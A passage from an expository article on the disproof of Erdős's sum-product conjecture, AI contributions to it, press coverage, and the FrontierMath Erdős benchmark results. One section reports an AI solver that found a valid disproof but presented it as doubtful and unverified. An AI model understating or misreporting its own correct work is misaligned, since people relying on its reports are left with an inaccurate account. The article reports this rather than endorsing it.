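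- |A|² ≈ (8πT²/p)^d,
- at most about (4T²·√(π/p))^d products,
- at most about (2^(1/p))^d · |A| sums.

The number of products is smaller than |A|² by a factor of about 3.5/√p per dimension. This factor is about 35 for p = 0.01 and grows without limit as p approaches 0, so it can outweigh C. For the sums, the factor 2^(1/p) is about 10^30 for p = 0.01, but it does not depend on T, so a large enough T makes it small compared with the size of A. T therefore corresponds to the width X of the box in the human proof, and 1/p corresponds to Y, the bound on the logarithms of the units.

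The two constructions are more closely related than they look. Multiplying a box of algebraic integers by a unit stretches the box in some directions and shrinks it in others, without changing its volume. In the proofs with units, A is made of many of these stretched copies. The star-shaped region already contains boxes with equally varied proportions, so the construction that uses it does not require units.

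These proofs don't use Dirichlet's unit theorem or the regulator, and collisions cannot occur because A is not built from pairs. But counting the algebraic integers in a star-shaped region is harder than counting them in a box.

### What the prompt gave away

Huang concludes that, in hindsight, a public model released before the human disproof was well capable of disproving the conjecture autonomously. The obvious objection is that the prompt revealed that the conjecture was false. Mathematicians had mostly tried to prove it for fifty years, and a model without that hint might do the same. Huang replies that the agent could attempt a proof and a disproof in separate runs, which would remove the hint and roughly double the cost.

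This is a reasonable answer for a problem that someone has already chosen. The prompt doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. One could even use the same confident wording in both runs, telling the AI in one that mathematicians had proved the conjecture and in the other that they had disproved it. One of these claims would be false, and somebody would have to detect any flawed proof from that run, but the run with the true claim would be the same as Huang's.

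Doubling the cost does not correct for how the problem was chosen. Huang chose this one because mathematicians had just solved it, and nobody has reported how often the same three prompts fail on problems that are still open. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint about AI results that "successes are announced and failures are not". Huang's experiment avoids this within the eight trials, which are all public, but not in the choice of problem.

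An AI company could also try every open Erdős problem. At 132,400 reasoning tokens per attempt, trying once to prove and once to disprove each of the 652 problems open in August 2026 would take about 173 million tokens. That is not much for such a company, but somebody would have to check 1,304 answers. Tsoukalas and colleagues have run a similar search with proofs that a computer can check. Their agent tried all 353 Erdős problem statements then in a public Lean collection and resolved nine, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.

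Such a search might still have missed the disproof. The Erdős problems website states the sum-product conjecture for integers, so a model would have had to switch to real numbers without being told to. Huang's prompt specified real numbers.

FrontierMath Erdős is closer to the conditions that mathematicians face, because the models had to decide for themselves whether each conjecture was true. The best model solved only 3 per cent of the problems. That result is not exactly comparable with Huang's seven out of eight, since the FrontierMath problems were chosen for their difficulty and needed proofs in Lean. But the contrast shows that a high success rate on one recently solved problem is a poor guide to how models will do on open problems in general.

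### A disproof that an AI system did not believe

The prompt also told the model that a proof existed and that experts had accepted it. *An unconditional chain, not asserted*, a short document hosted by Anthropic, suggests that this information mattered. It describes an AI solver that had to resolve the conjecture with no hints and no access to earlier work on the problem. The solver found a working disproof but refused to claim it.

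Its construction is close to the human one. It starts with a box of units whose values have size between 1/C and C for some constant C. It then picks elements one at a time from a box of algebraic integers, skipping any that equals one already picked times a quotient of two units from the first box. Multiplying the chosen elements by the units therefore never gives the same number twice. The counts of sums and products then work as in the other proofs, provided the box of units contains more than 5^d units.

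The solver first treated this last condition as an open hypothesis and presented its result as conditional. It then had every step independently checked for errors, and the check found two repairable defects. One constant was too small for the bound on sums, and the fields needed a bounded root discriminant, which the solver had not required.

The check also found that the hypothesis follows from known results. The number of units depends on the regulator, which a standard formula bounds using the residue of the field's zeta function. The solver had used a bound on the residue of about (log Δ)^d, where Δ is the discriminant. In fields with bounded root discriminant, log Δ is proportional to d, so this bound grows like d^d, which is far too fast. But the classical bound is about (log Δ/d)^d, which grows only exponentially. Combined with Martinet's towers, the classical bound gives enough units.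 The Mythos proof uses the same bound.

The solver had a disproof that saved about 0.00002 in the exponent and contradicted no known theorem, but it concluded that such a result was "far more likely to indicate an undetected error than to be true". Its final answer marked the argument for the number of units as unverified, cited the expert consensus in favour of the conjecture, and listed places where there might be an error, though the disproof contained none.

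Huang's reply does not address this case. The solver had already concluded that the conjecture was false, so it did not need to be told in a second run which side to take. It lacked a reason to trust its own proof. Huang's system prompt gave it one, the statement that mathematicians had accepted the theorem, but a prompt that only asks for a disproof would not. The document describes a single run and does not give the number of others, so readers cannot tell from it how often a solver would find the construction without hints, or how often it would then reject it.

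The solver's caution was reasonable, because a short argument from classical results that contradicts what experts have believed for decades usually does contain a mistake. Mathematicians had the same reason to doubt that the conjecture could fail. The unit distance proof weakened that doubt for Bloom and colleagues by showing that another widely believed conjecture was false.

The solver recommended that someone check the exact statements of the residue bound and the theorem about towers. A number theorist could have checked them against published sources, and would then have had a complete disproof. A proof in Lean would have removed the need to rely on the solver's judgement. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it if Lean's library lacks the standard results the argument uses.

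## How mathematicians and the press received the result

Bloom told New Scientist that the disproof surprised him because he had already thought about the problem quite a bit. OpenAI's proof made another attempt seem worth more effort. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes him as saying that once you know that something might be possible, you are "willing to try a bit harder to actually get it to work". Rambler's Russian version omits the "might", which implies that Bloom already knew the sum-product conjecture could be disproved. Nobody knew that in late May, when OpenAI's proof had shown only that number fields of large degree could refute a different conjecture.

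The simplicity of the construction surprised Bloom most. In Spektrum's *KI als Inspiration*, a German article from June, he adds that mathematicians now understand why the conjecture fails, which should help with many related problems. That understanding soon helped Roche-Newton and colleagues, who needed little more than one extra factorisation to get from the original sets to their theorem about AA+A+A.

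Misha Rudnev of the University of Bristol, who has worked on lower bounds for the problem, compared mathematics to a competitive sport. Exame quotes him as saying that as soon as a new idea appears, some people are ready to work 24 hours a day to find more applications for it. In this case, Althoefer improved the numerical constant the day after the date on the preprint, and Pohoata announced the counterexample to the Elekes–Rónyai conjecture four days after that.

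Bloom also hoped that the disproof would draw algebraic number theorists to such problems, which they had not paid much attention to. In the following months, much of the movement was in the other direction, as people working on communication complexity, algorithms and Fourier analysis took up number fields. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, stressed that AI can give humans new directions. Bloom had similarly written in the companion paper to OpenAI's proof that humans still have a vital role in improving such a proof and exploring its consequences. The sum-product disproof followed within about a week.

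### "Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!"

On 7 June a blogger at Computational Complexity announced the disproof in the style of an AI breakthrough announcement. *Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!* (2026) attributes the four mathematicians' success to "a thought-to-be-obsolete tool called thinking" and includes an invented Abel prize winner who had not expected humans to resolve Erdős problems so soon.

Among the jokes, the blogger argues seriously that the result matters. The conjecture was well known, so nobody could accuse humans of picking an obscure problem to look good, and the proof is readable. Its ingredients already existed, but the right combination was hard to find because algebraic number theory is not a standard tool in this field and most people believed the conjecture. The same is true of the AI proof that inspired it. Alon and colleagues write that the AI proof's crucial ideas can,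 at least in retrospect, be credited to earlier mathematicians, including Golod and Shafarevich.

The blogger accepts that the work was mostly human, reasoning that people whose AI had done it would brag about it. That is a fair guess about an AI company, but mathematicians might want to play down a model's help. The preprint's statement crediting GPT-5.5 Pro with one particular lemma is therefore better evidence.

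The blogger also suggests that disproving the conjecture for real numbers was easier than proving it for whole numbers would be, since a disproof takes only a counterexample, while a proof would have to cover every finite set. A single finite set would not be enough to disprove the conjecture, but the contrast still holds, because the mathematicians could choose sets that were easy to count.

In one of the two futures the post describes, such results will stay rare, because this one needed a "perfect storm" of a counterexample, known mathematics and an interesting question. The same combination has since produced several more counterexamples, including those to the Elekes–Rónyai and local Mizohata–Takeuchi conjectures. But they all depend on number fields of large degree, so they provide little evidence of how often a new idea of this kind will appear.

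In July the blogger returned to the subject in Computational Complexity's *Would Erdos have been happy with the resolution* (2026), and wrote that whether a proof is interesting and understandable matters more than whether the conjecture turns out to be true or false.

### What the press reported

Much of the later coverage took its quotations from Alex Wilkins's article in New Scientist. Exame and Rambler retold the story at length, Spektrum published a full article on it, and Smithsonian magazine gave it a few lines in a longer piece about the unit distance problem. The articles differ on when Erdős made the conjecture, what AI contributed, and what happened to the question about integers.

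| | Date of the conjecture | Role of AI | Integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambler | 1976 | Inspiration and one lemma | "Still true" |
| Exame | 1976 | Inspiration | Erdős may have been right |
| Spektrum | 1974 | Inspiration | Unsolved |
| Smithsonian magazine | 1970s | Source of similar techniques | Not mentioned |

All three dates are defensible, because Erdős had the idea 18 months before the 1976 conference. The Computational Complexity post also gives 1976, but cites a paper in the Israel Journal of Mathematics that the blogger could not find online.

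The coverage is fairly accurate about authorship. None of these outlets credits AI with the disproof, although Exame's headline says a mathematical AI helped solve the problem. Only Rambler mentions the lemma. Bloom and colleagues call the proof almost entirely human. Exame also describes Bloom as the leader of the work, but the preprint lists names alphabetically and gives no sign that he led it.

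Spektrum covers the integers best, explaining that Erdős was really thinking of ordinary whole numbers and that the problem remains unsolved for them. But it also says the result applies only to sets of strange numbers, namely algebraic integers and p-adic numbers, which makes the result sound narrower than it is. The algebraic integers in the counterexample are real numbers, so the conjecture is false for real numbers. Smithsonian magazine says the mathematicians cracked the conjecture, which could easily lead readers to conclude that no part of it is still open.

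Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (3 August 2026) opens with the unit distance proof and calls it influential because related techniques solved "other important problems" within a few days. Only the real-number version of the sum-product conjecture fits that description.

More seriously, some of the coverage describes a weaker conjecture than the one that was disproved. According to Exame, Erdős conjectured that a set's sums and products cannot both be few. If "few" means not many more than the numbers in the set, this is a theorem, and the disproof does not affect it. Bloom and colleagues disproved only the much stronger claim that either the number of sums or the number of products is always close to the square of the set's size.

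Rambler and Exame also try to explain the construction. Both say the mathematicians replaced a geometric progression, such as the powers of 2, with a progression in many dimensions, which makes the number of sums much smaller. This describes the units reasonably well but leaves out the box of algebraic integers, which the argument also needs.

### Why nobody had found it earlier

Bloom thinks experts had been looking for a subtle saving from number theory, when a trivial saving repeated in many dimensions was enough.

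The older examples fit this account. The multiplication table and the sets that Erdős and Szemerédi built in 1983 both depend on how whole numbers factor into primes, and both save less than any fixed power of |A|. The disproof saves a factor of 2 per dimension on the products, a saving that is easy to find among small whole numbers.

Specialisation is another explanation. In The Indian Express's *AI solved an 80-year maths problem*, Bloom says that mathematicians tend to have depth rather than breadth, so all of them may miss what a powerful technique could do in a different field. This explanation fits the unit distance problem better than the sum-product problem, because someone who worked on sums and products already knew the right objects. Zhelezov, one of the disproof's four authors, had written in 2020 about sets of units in number fields of very large degree.

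Expectations probably mattered too. Bloom ranked the unit distance problem among his top ten Erdős problems, thought a solution was a long way off, and like most people expected a proof rather than a disproof. For the sum-product conjecture, two experiments with AI help to separate the effect of expectations from that of technique. The model in Huang's trials was told that the conjecture was false but not given the unit distance proof, and it nearly always succeeded. The solver described in *An unconditional chain, not asserted* had neither the hint nor the proof, and it found a disproof that it did not accept as correct. For these models, being confident in a disproof seems to have been harder than finding one. The four mathematicians got both confidence and a technique from OpenAI's proof, so their own case cannot show which mattered more.

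OpenAI's model had no such encouragement when it worked on unit distances. Bloom read the reasoning that the company released and noticed that the model kept going despite good reasons to stop. One possible reason is that no single field improves on Erdős's bound, as Sawin calculated. A mathematician who tried a few fields might well have given up before letting the degree grow.

The released reasoning is limited evidence, though. Smithsonian magazine reports that OpenAI withheld the model's original output and published a "rewritten summary" of its chain of thought, along with a proof that mathematicians had rewritten. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University, complained that the company had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources.

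Ochigame co-wrote the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians published on 2 June. It urges researchers to disclose the AI tools they use, take responsibility for accuracy, and cite earlier work that an AI may have drawn on. Bloom and colleagues had already disclosed which model they used and which lemma it suggested.

Sawin told Gizmodo that, as far as anyone could tell, humans had not come up with the idea behind the AI proof, but that they could have. He thought the model had not solved an impossible problem, though what it did was "not nothing".

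### Counting the failures

If a model's main advantage is that it keeps trying, readers need to know how often it keeps trying and finds nothing. Bloom has warned that AI companies rarely report such failures. He and Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator".

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, had wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that were already in the literature. Bloom called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution.

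Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent resolved nine statements, which belong to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved.

Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, fixes the list of problems in advance and reports every result. Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose proof or disproof would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. He estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems at this level.

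Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours. It works without internet access or human help, but has a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program checks the Lean proof it submits. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, which gave it a score of 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

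According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the other 338 of the 340 attempts ran out of budget without a verified proof. GPT-6 Astra got a larger budget than the rules allowed because its final prices were about twice what Epoch AI had assumed. Most of its failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. The set-up keeps a model working until it succeeds or reaches a limit, so these failures cannot be the result of giving up early.

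Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Counting all attempts, it solved five of the conjectures:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers in which all subsets have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
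| 126 | Prime factors of the sums of pairs from a set | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates for graphs that avoid a fixed pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI made between two and five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The successes were concentrated on a few problems, two of which the model solved every time. As in Huang's trials, a high success rate on one problem is a poor predictor of success on another.

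The table also bears on the Computational Complexity blogger's point about counterexamples. Three of the five results are proofs, so models can do more than find counterexamples. But a counterexample did settle the oldest of the five problems, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Suppose a set contains n whole numbers, none larger than N, and no two of its subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 up to 2^(n−1) form such a set. Erdős thought N always had to be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and called this "perhaps my first serious problem". GPT-6 Astra showed that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n for suitable large n. It built the sets from matrices of growing size, and Bloom later recast the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural.

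A score of 3 per cent may understate the models' mathematical ability, because they must formalise everything they find. OpenAI's original proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep theorem. The sum-product disproof also uses towers of number fields, so a model that found it under the benchmark's rules could still have run out of money while writing it in Lean.

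The score is also no longer a good guide to how many of these problems AI can solve when it isn't limited to a small fixed budget. Epoch AI keeps a public list of solutions from any source, human or AI, which covered 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release that month, in which OpenAI published more than 700 proofs. Again, the list does not record how many outside attempts failed, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

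The sum-product conjecture for integers, which is still open, is one of the 68. All five models tried it in the benchmark run and failed.
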